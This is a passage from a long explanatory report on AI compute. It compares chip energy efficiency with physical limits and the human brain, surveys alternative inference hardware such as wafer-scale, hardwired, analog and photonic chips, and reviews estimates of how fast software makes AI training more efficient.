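| 4-bit | 4.7×10^15 | none | 9×10^12 | 1.5×10^13 | 310× |

From the H100 to Rubin, Nvidia's chips became only 1.2 times as efficient at 16 bits and 2.7 times as efficient at 8 bits. At 16 bits, Rubin is less efficient than the B200. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) attributes such results to the rise in power per chip, from about 1 kilowatt to as much as 2.3 kilowatts. If Rubin ran at the same speed on its original 1.8 kilowatts, the gaps in the last column would be about a fifth smaller.

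The gap is widest at 4 bits because, under Ho and colleagues' rule, an operation needs a quarter of the energy when the number of bits halves, while Rubin's speed only doubles from 8 bits to 4. The 4-bit efficiency limit may be too high, because chips usually add up 4-bit products at higher precision, and that addition doesn't take less energy when the inputs have fewer bits.

The 2.7-fold gain in four years at 8 bits is 28% a year, the same as Nvidia's long-run rate excluding gains from shorter numbers and sparsity. At that rate, closing a 150-fold gap would take about 20 years, or 14 to 27 years if the estimated limit is off by a factor of five in either direction. Progress would probably slow well before then, since the easiest savings tend to come first.

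A limit on operations per joule matters less for cost today than it eventually will. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, compared with $30,000 for the chip. If chips became very cheap, electricity would determine the price of compute. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the arithmetic in training Llama 3 70B costs about $124,000 at the H100's peak 16-bit efficiency and would cost about $600 at the 16-bit efficiency limit.

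### The Landauer limit

The Landauer limit applies to any machine that erases information, whether or not it uses CMOS. A thought experiment shows where the limit comes from.

Suppose a single gas molecule in a box stores one bit. On the left side of a partition it means 0, and on the right it means 1. To erase the bit, someone removes the partition and uses a piston to push the molecule into the left half, wherever it was before. The box now always holds 0, and the old value is lost. A single molecule at temperature T exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin. Halving the volume therefore takes this much work:

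W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The molecule's energy depends only on temperature, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the heat is 2.9×10^-21 joules per erasure, which allows about 3.5×10^20 erasures per joule.

Forethought assumed that each 8-bit operation erases ten bits. Eight are lost because two 8-bit numbers go in and only one comes out, and the other two allow for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of about 3×10^19 FLOP/J, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude above Forethought's estimate of about 10^13 FLOP/J for current chips.

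### Ten erasures or five hundred?

Ten erasures per operation is far too few for the circuits that chips use today. A multiplier is made of many small logic gates, and a gate that takes two bits and outputs one loses information each time it runs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites an estimate that the most efficient existing type of multiplier erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers. At 8 bits, that is 512 erasures, which lowers the limit to 7×10^17 operations per joule. Carlsmith also notes that current chips erase about one bit per transistor switch, and that an 8-bit multiplier has around 3,000 transistors. If all of them switched, the limit would be about 10^17 operations per joule.

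In principle, though, a calculation doesn't need even ten erasures. If a circuit keeps one of its inputs, the other can be recovered from the answer, so no information is lost. Reversible computing builds on this idea. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, argues that the unavoidable energy use comes from memory rather than arithmetic. A digital bit has two stable states, and resetting it destroys the record of which one it was in. Tkachenko analysed an idealised network of elastic parts that has a single resting position for each input. If the input changes slowly enough, the network gives back all the work put into it.

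At its highest usable speed, this network would need about kT of energy for each number in its widest layer. For a network as wide as Llama 3 70B, that is about 10^-16 joules per pass. Ten erasures per operation would require about 4×10^-9 joules for one token, over 30 million times as much. Tkachenko's result is for a simple layered network rather than a Transformer, and nobody has built such a machine at this scale. But it does show that physics doesn't require ten erasures per operation, which is an assumption about the machine's design.

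### Why real switches need a margin

A switch that uses only kT ln 2 of energy, the Landauer limit, would be unreliable, because random thermal motion has about the same energy and would keep flipping it. It would also be very slow. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that reaching the limit requires a system to stay in equilibrium throughout, and concludes that any calculation in a finite time must therefore use more energy.

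*Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) puts the minimum energy for a practical switching event at roughly 2kT ln(1/p), where p is the probability of an error. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 GHz. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip has about 5×10^26 switching events a year. To average one error a year, p must be about 2×10^-27, so each event needs about 123kT, or 177 times the Landauer limit.

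Neural networks can tolerate some errors, but allowing them saves little energy because the energy required depends on the logarithm of the error probability p. With one error in every ten billion switches, which is more than a billion errors per second on the same chip, switching would still take 66 times the Landauer limit.

Memory cells have a similar trade-off. In SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, the error rate falls exponentially with the square of the energy a cell gives off, according to *Reliability and entropy production in non-equilibrium electronic memories* (2021). If a cell made an error once in a thousand tries, doubling that energy would reduce errors to about one in a trillion.

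If each operation takes 512 erasures, each at 177 times the minimum energy, the limit for 8-bit arithmetic falls to about 4×10^15 operations per joule. That is 500 times better than Rubin, a gap of 2.7 orders of magnitude rather than Forethought's 6.5. It is also about three times Ho and colleagues' 8-bit limit for CMOS, though the two limits are close partly because both allow a similar margin for noise. Still, the agreement suggests that nearly four of Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude depend on machines that work very differently from today's, by erasing far fewer bits or switching much more gently.

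### Is the brain more efficient?

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which makes it a natural benchmark for chips, but the compute needed to match it is harder to estimate. Carlsmith found it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough.

The main method was to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives a signal roughly once per second. One FLOP per signal would give 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. The estimated range is wider than that because the number of operations per signal and the average signal rate are both uncertain.

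Dividing by 20 watts gives an efficiency that can be compared with Rubin's peak of 7.6×10^12 8-bit operations per joule. Sharma prefers a figure of 10^12 for current hardware because real workloads lose energy to moving data, cooling and idle time.

| FLOP/s needed to match the brain | FLOP/J at 20 watts | Compared with Rubin's 8-bit peak | Compared with 10^12 FLOP/J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 5×10^11 | Chip 15× better | Chip 2× better |
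| 10^14 | 5×10^12 | Chip 1.5× better | Brain 5× better |
| 10^15 | 5×10^13 | Brain 7× better | Brain 50× better |
| 10^16 | 5×10^14 | Brain 70× better | Brain 500× better |
| 10^17 | 5×10^15 | Brain 700× better | Brain 5,000× better |

The chip and the brain would be equally efficient if the brain performed 1.5×10^14 FLOP/s by the first comparison, or 2×10^13 by the second. Sharma concludes that the brain is still 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient, but he assumes it performs 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which leaves out the lower half of Carlsmith's range. With Carlsmith's best guess, the brain is 7 to 50 times as efficient as the chip.

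A conventional chip at Ho and colleagues' 8-bit limit could perform about 2×10^16 operations per second on 20 watts, which would at least match the brain's efficiency across most of Carlsmith's range of estimates. The brain is far from the Landauer limit. At that limit and at body temperature, 20 watts would be enough to erase 7×10^21 bits per second, or 7 million for every FLOP if the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s.

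Comparing energy per token of text avoids having to define a brain operation, and it can reverse the ranking of chips and brains. A B200 serving Llama 3 70B to 50 users at once can produce up to about 2,360 tokens per second, which at 1 kilowatt is 0.4 joules per token. A person speaking at 150 words per minute produces about 3 tokens per second, so the brain uses about 6 joules per token. Chips therefore already use less energy than brains to produce ordinary text. The comparison favors the chip, though, because a speaker's brain is also seeing, moving and remembering, and because Llama 3 70B is much less capable than a person in many ways.

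## Could a different kind of hardware do much better?

Some alternatives to GPUs already generate text several times faster, and one start-up also claims to use a tenth of the power. For frontier models, the clearest gain so far is speed. The best evidence is for digital chips that avoid fetching parameters from separate memory. Analog, photonic and other less conventional designs have mostly run small networks, and their energy figures often cover only a single component.

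### Keeping the whole model in on-chip memory

An accelerator usually keeps a model's parameters in memory chips beside the processor, and fetching them limits how fast the model can generate text. Groq, a company whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, keeps them in SRAM on the processor. Nvidia's version, the Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of 256 chips. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 MB of SRAM that it can read at 150 trillion bytes per second. Together the chips have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, but they hold only 128 GB, less than a single B200 GPU.

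Splitting a model over so many chips requires many small data transfers. On most systems, each transfer begins with requests and confirmations, which can take longer than sending the data. Groq's software instead plans every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so a chip can send each result as soon as it is ready.

Nvidia reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on this rack with Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, and a text of 100,000 tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, the rack could read the whole model in under 2 microseconds, but each token took about 290 microseconds. Memory bandwidth is therefore no longer the bottleneck, and most of the time is probably spent on steps that must run one after another. The published result doesn't include energy use. Nvidia's claim that adding LPX racks to Rubin brings 10 times more revenue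 per watt is a projection.

Cerebras avoids most links between chips by leaving the silicon in one piece. Manufacturers normally print many chips on a wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras instead connects 84 identical sections of a wafer into one chip with 900,000 cores and 44 GB of SRAM. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed its model GPT-5.6 Sol on these wafers at up to 750 tokens per second. Cerebras (2026) says the model kept the same parameters and precision as on OpenAI's standard service and finished a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times faster. These figures come from the company, but they cover a complete system running a frontier model at full quality.

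*Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) explains why the wafers have not replaced GPUs. Three generations of wafers held 18, 40 and 44 GB of memory. The last increase was small because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking and a chip that already fills the wafer cannot grow. Each wafer can exchange only 150 GB per second with the outside, a sixth of what a Blackwell GPU can. All 84 sections of the wafer have to be identical, so Cerebras would have to repeat any extra link circuits in the middle, where they would be useless.

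For the price of 24 Cerebras systems, which together hold about 1 TB of SRAM, a customer could buy five GB300 racks with about 100 TB of memory. The extra memory lets the GPUs serve many more users at once, so they produce more tokens in total for the same money.

The newest Cerebras system runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, find that it also draws nearly twice the power, so it does hardly any more work per watt. They estimate that serving 256 requests at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at its full context of a million tokens, would take about 40 systems, over $20 million and a megawatt of power.

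### Building one model into the circuit

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a model's parameters into the chip's circuitry, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, chief executive Ljubisa Bajic reports 17,000 tokens per second for one user, at a tenth of the power and a twentieth of the construction cost of existing systems. Anyone can check the speed in a public demo, but the power and cost figures are the company's own.

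The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports that Cerebras runs the same model at about 2,000 tokens per second, and that Groq's earlier service ran it at about 600. Its author has worked for Taalas as a contractor, but writes that rounding the parameters to between 3 and 6 bits clearly made the model worse. Bajic also acknowledges some loss of quality and says the next generation will use standard 4-bit numbers. Part of the HC1's advantage therefore comes from running a less accurate copy of the model.

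Size is a harder problem. The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that manufacturing equipment can print. At that density, DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 200 chips for its 1.6 trillion parameters. The model uses only 3% of its parameters for any one token, so with a single user, nearly all of the silicon would be idle. Taalas says its second generation is much denser, and planned to put a frontier model on it this winter. The Kaitchup reports that a figure of 12,000 tokens per second for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 comes from a simulation.

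A fixed model also goes out of date. Developers can adjust the HC1's model with small sets of extra parameters, but a new model needs new chips. Manufacturers print each layer of a chip through a photomask, a kind of stencil, and different parameters require different masks. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the obvious way to build OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss into silicon would require masks costing over $6 billion.

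Their cheaper design relies on the fact that a 4-bit parameter can have only 16 different values. Suppose the inputs 2, 5, 4 and 1 have the parameters 3, 1, 3 and 1. The circuit first adds the inputs that share a parameter, and then multiplies each sum once:

3 × (2 + 4) + 1 × (5 + 1) = 24

This takes two multiplications instead of four. In gpt-oss, which uses 2,880 inputs for each output, it takes 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The wiring determines which inputs go into which sum, so the chips differ only in their upper layers of wires and can share 60 of their 70 masks. Liu and colleagues estimate that the first set of chips would cost $184 million to set up, and that each new version of the parameters would cost another $44 million.

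"Hardwired-Neuron Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates" proposes a chip with the weights of one model, gpt-oss, built into its wiring. It calculates that the chip would produce about 1,000 times as many tokens per joule as an H100. The chip has not been made, and the comparison is far too favourable to it. The paper's figures imply that the H100 produces only 45 tokens per second. But gpt-oss uses about 5 billion parameters per token, which take up 2.5 GB at 4 bits, and an H100 has enough memory bandwidth to read that much about 1,300 times per second. Even with this weak baseline, the chip's estimated advantage per dollar is only 8.6-fold if the owner updates the model every year.

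### How much would free multiplication save?

Several of the less conventional designs aim to make multiplication extremely cheap. Amdahl's law limits how much that can help. If one part of the work takes a share p of the energy and becomes s times more efficient, the whole system becomes more efficient by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose multiplication takes 40% of a system's energy. Making it ten times more efficient improves the whole system's efficiency by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.6. If multiplication used no energy, the factor would be 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7. A tenfold gain for the whole system requires improving a part that takes at least 90% of the energy.

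The same reasoning applies to chips that never fetch parameters. When a B200 runs Llama 3 70B for one user with a text of 8,192 tokens, eliminating parameter fetches would cut memory traffic 14-fold. With 50 such users, it would cut traffic only 1.3-fold, because most of the traffic is KV caches.

Chips with built-in parameters therefore have the greatest advantage when they serve few users and process short texts. Taalas tested the HC1 with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but coding agents often work with much longer inputs. Xie and colleagues collected a sample of 432,000 requests from coding agents, in which the median input was about 96,000 tokens.

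### Multiplying with electric currents

Analog in-memory computing does the multiplication inside the memory. As *ROMER* (2026) describes, a chip stores each parameter as the conductance of a memory device, which is how easily current flows through it. The devices sit at the crossings of a grid of wires. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows, and the current through each device equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents in the same column add up, so each column computes a sum of products at once.

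Conductance cannot be negative, so the chip needs extra devices for negative parameters. With inputs 3 and 2 and parameters 1 and −2, one column collects a current of 1×3 = 3 and another collects 2×2 = 4. Subtracting the second from the first gives the correct answer, −1.

*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) describes a chip of this kind that IBM and Micron built with flash memory, the type used in solid-state drives. Its errors are about as large as those from rounding the parameters to 3 bits. The team tested it on image-recognition networks with 11 million parameters. With 10 categories, the chip scored 95.96%, compared with 96.39% for the same network in software. The gap was wider with 100 categories, at 76.57% against 79.80%. The chip did only the matrix multiplications, and software did everything else.

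Narayanan and colleagues also list the efficiency of other in-memory chips. The table sets some of them beside two Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Operations per joule | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analog, flash memory (2026) | 4.2×10^12 | Memory array and its circuits |
| Analog, phase-change memory (2023) | 2.0×10^13 | Memory array and its circuits |
| Analog, resistive memory (2025) | 2.1×10^13 | Memory array and its circuits |
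| Digital in-memory computing (2026) | 6.3×10^13 | 8-bit arithmetic, without loading parameters |
| Nvidia's experimental digital chip (2023) | 9.6×10^13 | Small test chip, 4-bit numbers, half of them zero |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4.5×10^12 | Whole product at its 8-bit peak |

The analog components in this table are less efficient than the best digital ones. One likely reason is that an analog chip must convert each column's current back into a digital number. Precision is another weakness. A 64-core IBM chip from 2023 reached 63.1 trillion operations per second, but only 16.1 trillion in its high-precision mode, according to *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age*. Its effective precision was 3 to 4 bits.

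However, GPUs rarely reach their peak when they generate text. In the example with 50 users, the B200 keeps its arithmetic units busy only 6% of the time. If it draws 1 kilowatt, it performs about 3×10^11 useful operations per joule. An analog array that performs 4.2×10^12 operations per joule would be about 13 times better, provided the rest of the system used no energy. This difference is a good reason to keep parameters next to the arithmetic units, but digital chips can do that too.

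The usual analog memory technologies also cannot fit large Transformers on a chip of practical size, according to *MXFormer* (2026). At the density of IBM's best 2023 chip, Llama 3 70B would cover about a square metre of silicon. At the density of the new flash chip, it would need only about 14,000 square millimetres, or 17 chips the size of the HC1. The flash chip is still only half as dense as the HC1.

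Researchers have so far shown analog chips working with much smaller models. Mackin, Rasch and colleagues ran a Transformer with 7.1 million distinct parameters (*Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*), and its average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8% below the software version's. Ambrogio and colleagues ran a speech model with 45 million parameters (*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, 2023). Their chip left out the digital cores and memory that a commercial product would need, so its efficiency is weak evidence of how efficient a complete system would be.

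Attention is a further difficulty because the KV cache grows with every token and flash memory is slow to rewrite. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* proposes storing the cache as electric charge in cells that a chip can rewrite quickly. These cells are also imperfect, so developers cannot simply load an existing model onto them.

### Light, spikes and noise

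A photonic chip multiplies with light. A component called a modulator lets through a set fraction of a beam, so a modulator set to 50% dims a beam of brightness 4 to brightness 2. A detector that receives several beams adds them together. The multiplication itself takes almost no energy, but the lasers, modulators and detectors use energy, and so does converting numbers into light and back. Optical components are also far larger than transistors, because the wavelength of the light limits how small they can be.

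In 2025 the US company Lightmatter described a photonic processor in the journal *Nature*. It ran several modest-sized networks at close to normal accuracy and performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using about 80 watts. That is 8×10^11 operations per joule, about 60% of the H100's peak efficiency at the same precision. The result shows that photonic chips can be accurate enough to run such networks, but it doesn't show that they save energy.

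Light is more obviously useful for carrying data between chips. AMD (2025) bought the photonics company Enosemi for this purpose, and Cerebras is developing an optical layer that could increase the limited bandwidth between its wafers.

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons, which send brief signals, or spikes, only when they have something to pass on. Some save work by calculating only what has changed. For example, a layer whose matrix has rows (1, −2) and (3, 1) turns the input (3, 2) into (−1, 11). If the next input is (3, 3), only the second number has changed, by 1. The chip can add the second column, (−2, 1), to the old result and get (−3, 12) with half the multiplications.

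This works well for a security camera, where most of the picture stays the same. It probably helps much less with a language model, because each new token changes most of the numbers that pass between layers. In 2025 researchers reported preliminary results for a language model with 370 million parameters on Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. The model ran up to three times as fast as a Transformer on a small GPU and used half the energy. The researchers had also replaced the model's matrix multiplications with simpler operations, so the gains did not come only from the chip.

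Thermodynamic chips use electrical noise to make random choices. An ordinary chip needs many operations to produce a random number, whereas a noisy circuit produces one naturally. The US start-up Extropic designs circuits that output 1 with an adjustable probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is a weighted sum of the outputs of neighbouring circuits. The probability is 50% when x is 0 and 88% when x is 2. When many such circuits update repeatedly, they settle into patterns that resemble the training data, much as restricted Boltzmann machines do.

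Extropic estimated in 2025 that its proposed chip for random sampling could match a GPU on a very simple image-generation test using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. A language model makes only one random choice per token, while Llama 3 70B, for example, does 1.4×10^11 ordinary operations to produce each token. By Amdahl's law, making the random choice with no energy at all would barely reduce the total. The approach could save a lot of energy only if developers found sampling-based models as capable as Transformers.

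### Computing without erasing bits

An ordinary chip charges a wire to represent a 1 and later drains the charge away, which turns all of its energy into heat. Reversible chips try to recover most of that energy. They raise the voltage gradually, which wastes less energy in the wire's resistance:

energy lost ≈ (RC / T) × CV²

Charging a wire abruptly loses CV²/2 of energy, where C is the capacitance and V the final voltage. Charging it over a time of 20RC, where R is the resistance, loses CV²/20, a tenth as much. The circuit then has to return the charge to the power supply by running the step backwards. It can do that only if it has kept the information about which wires it charged, so it must avoid erasing bits along the way. Today's chips are so far above the Landauer limit that recovering charge matters much more than going below the limit.

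Vaire, a start-up that develops reversible chips, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy in its circuits. The test used small circuits, not a processor running a neural network.

The main obstacle is that slow chips are expensive. Suppose a reversible chip used a tenth of an H100's energy per operation but ran at a tenth of its speed. Matching one H100 would take ten chips and save $2,700 in electricity over five years. Even if each chip cost only $3,000, a tenth of the H100's price, the nine extra chips would cost $27,000, ten times the savings. Reversible computing pays off only if chips become much cheaper relative to electricity, or if designers find a way to recover energy at high speed.

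### Can the alternatives displace GPUs?

GPUs also benefit from mature software, established factories and models designed for them, an example of the hardware lottery. Their steady improvement makes them harder to catch up with. At the recent rate, the performance per dollar of mainstream chips grows 2.2- to 3.3-fold in the two to three years it takes to develop a new chip, so a design that is three times better on paper could have no advantage left by the time it reaches customers. Buyers of alternative chips also risk losing support. When AMD hired the engineers of Untether AI, a Canadian maker of inference chips, Untether stopped supporting its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD scoops entire Untether AI chip team*.

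Nvidia's engineers have a technical reason to doubt that specialised chips can do much better. Dally estimates that matrix instructions have so little overhead left that a chip with no instructions would do just 1.2 times as much arithmetic per joule. But Nvidia profits when customers share this doubt, and the estimate leaves out the energy and time needed to fetch parameters from main memory, which is where Groq, Cerebras and Taalas make their savings. About a year after Dally's talk, Nvidia made a $20 billion deal with Groq, as Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) reports.

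Other large companies are also paying for alternatives. OpenAI has committed to buying 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, and AMD (2026) agreed in August to acquire Taalas. Electricity shortages are part of the reason. SemiAnalysis explains that the power available in data centres limits OpenAI more than its budget does, so OpenAI designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, for performance per watt. In OpenAI's *Jalapeño first results*, the chip has about 1.5 times the peak performance per watt of a competing system on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters. The gain is modest, and OpenAI calculated it from the chips' rated power rather than the power they drew, but it applies to a large model.

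Customers seem to be paying for speed at least as much as for energy savings. The fast version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times as much as the standard one and was advertised as 2.5 times as fast. Xie and colleagues report that the fast version accounted for 80% of their spending on AI in April 2026. They also expect developers to design some models around Cerebras's wafers, which would weaken the advantage GPUs get from models designed for them.

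For now, the alternatives mostly work alongside GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) sells the LPX as an extension to its Rubin racks. The GPUs can process the prompt while the LPX generates the answer. AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs.

Training stands to gain less than inference from these alternatives. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training. A chip with fixed parameters cannot train a model, because training changes the parameters. Faster access to memory would also help training much less than inference. The alternatives with the best evidence are therefore more likely to make finished models faster and cheaper to run than to speed up the growth of training compute.

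## How fast is AI becoming more efficient through better software?

Better software reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given ability severalfold each year. The best-known estimate for language models is about 3× a year, and others range from 2.5× to 60×. Much of the gap arises because the estimates measure different things. Matching an existing model gets easier much faster than building a better one does, and the cost of running a finished model changes at a different rate.

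### How to measure a software gain

Researchers can't observe software gains directly. Instead, they use models' test scores and estimated training compute to work out how much of the improvement extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to software, which here includes better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity growth, as the part of economic growth that extra inputs don't explain.

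One approach is to pick a fixed score and find the least compute that any model has used to reach it. If the record is 10^24 FLOP one year and 10^23 FLOP the next, the compute-equivalent gain is 10. This method needs few assumptions, but the result depends on a handful of record-setting models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million.

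The other approach is to fit a formula to many models that predicts ability from compute and release date. Suppose ten times as much compute raises a test score by 10 points, and scores at fixed compute rise by 5 points a year. A year of better software then has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(5/10) ≈ 3.2. This method uses all the data, but a wrong formula can make the result badly wrong.

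### From image networks to language models

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, at OpenAI, retrained popular image networks to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute needed fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, which is 1.7× a year. By 2019, about 10^16 FLOP was enough.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, instead fitted a formula to more than a hundred image networks. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months, a 2.5× efficiency gain per year. The 95% interval is 4 to 25 months, or 8× to 1.4× per year.

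Ho and colleagues did the same for language models. They started from the scaling law and replaced the number of parameters, N, and of training tokens, D, with effective values that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(at) and D_eff = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which developers got better at using parameters and data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. For example, if models needed half as many parameters every 24 months and half as much data every 12 months, they would need an eighth of the compute after 24 months, which is a halving every 8 months.

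The fit to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 gives a halving of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. Over the same period, growth in compute improved the models more than better software did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of 2× to 6× a year from a 2024 study, which appears to be the same interval and so adds no independent support. With newer data, Epoch AI puts the interval at 1.5× to 64× a year.

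### Higher estimates from benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then post-train the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Later studies use benchmark scores, which reflect some of the gains from post-training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. To isolate the effect of compute, it compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share their data and methods and differ mainly in compute. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised ability by 0.168 points. At fixed compute, frontier models gained 0.297 points a year, so better software had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

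| Family used to measure the effect of compute | Points gained when compute rises e-fold | Software gain per year | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

Extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so using their figure raises the estimated share of the field's progress that came from software. The team found no reason for the difference and trusted the Llama 3.1 figure least. Each family has only four models, so the central estimate depends heavily on twelve models from one company.

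*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measured ability by how long humans take to do the software tasks that AI agents can complete. It estimated a software gain of about 3.5× a year, for which Epoch AI lists a 95% interval of 2× to 40×.

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Scher tracked the least compute used to reach each of twelve score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, between 2023 and 2025. Efficiency rose 16× a year at the median level and about 60× a year in a weighted average, but the figures for single levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×. Scher's best guess was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

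Two Alibaba models show how such a fast rate can arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40× a year. The newer model reasons at length before it answers, which makes it more expensive to run despite its smaller size. But reasoning doesn't explain the whole saving in training compute, because the two models were already about equally good before post-training.

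In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led both of Epoch AI's studies of language models, reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of a 10× efficiency gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The estimate is meant to cover all training, including post-training. Ho considers the evidence poor, but thinks it unlikely that several different methods would all show rapid progress by coincidence. Individual comparisons also support a gain of several times a year. For example, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much better on MMLU, a test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

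Other informal guesses are somewhat lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as guessing about 4× a year in 2025, and *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives about 6.3×. The choice of estimate affects whether software or compute seems to contribute more to AI progress. Training compute has grown 5× a year, so software contributes more to the growth of effective compute if it improves 10× a year, and less if it improves 3×.

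### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on how much compute an older method would have needed to match today's best model, and nobody trains a model that large with outdated methods.

Catch-up is usually faster because followers can learn from the leader. They can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation, and they already know that the result is possible.

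Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a large gap between the two rates in a single dataset of 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. Software improvements shared by the whole field raised efficiency 7.5-fold over roughly 20 months, or a little over 3× a year. Over the whole dataset, the minimum compute used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

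Part of that fall comes from how researchers count compute. The record 50-fold fall comes from Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller version to imitate the original. The count leaves out the compute used to train the original, which was several times more than that used for the 2023 model that Minitron is compared with. Another company could get the same saving only if it had a larger model to copy.

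At the frontier, most of the improvement came from compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30% to 85% while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. According to the fitted formula, the extra compute alone should have raised the score by more than that. Software gains should have added about a third as much as compute did, but GPT-4.5 scored lower than the formula predicted. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, but Mertens and colleagues found similar patterns without such estimates. They left out reasoning models, so their result is weak evidence about the newest systems.

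### Post-training and the choice of benchmark

Progress appears to have sped up since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch AI's index of the best models' abilities has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Growth in training compute has not sped up to match, which suggests that rates of software progress fitted to data from before 2024 are too low for current models. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests.

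Developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training. A study that counts the higher scores from post-training but not the compute used to get them will overstate the software gain. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which figures for training compute never include.

The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with difficult mathematics problems, the gain from shared software rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, possibly because developers have worked especially hard on mathematics. Developers can also train models for well-known tests in ways that help less with ordinary work, which would make software progress look faster than it is. Ho thinks this calls for only a small correction, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

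### Do better laboratories use more compute?

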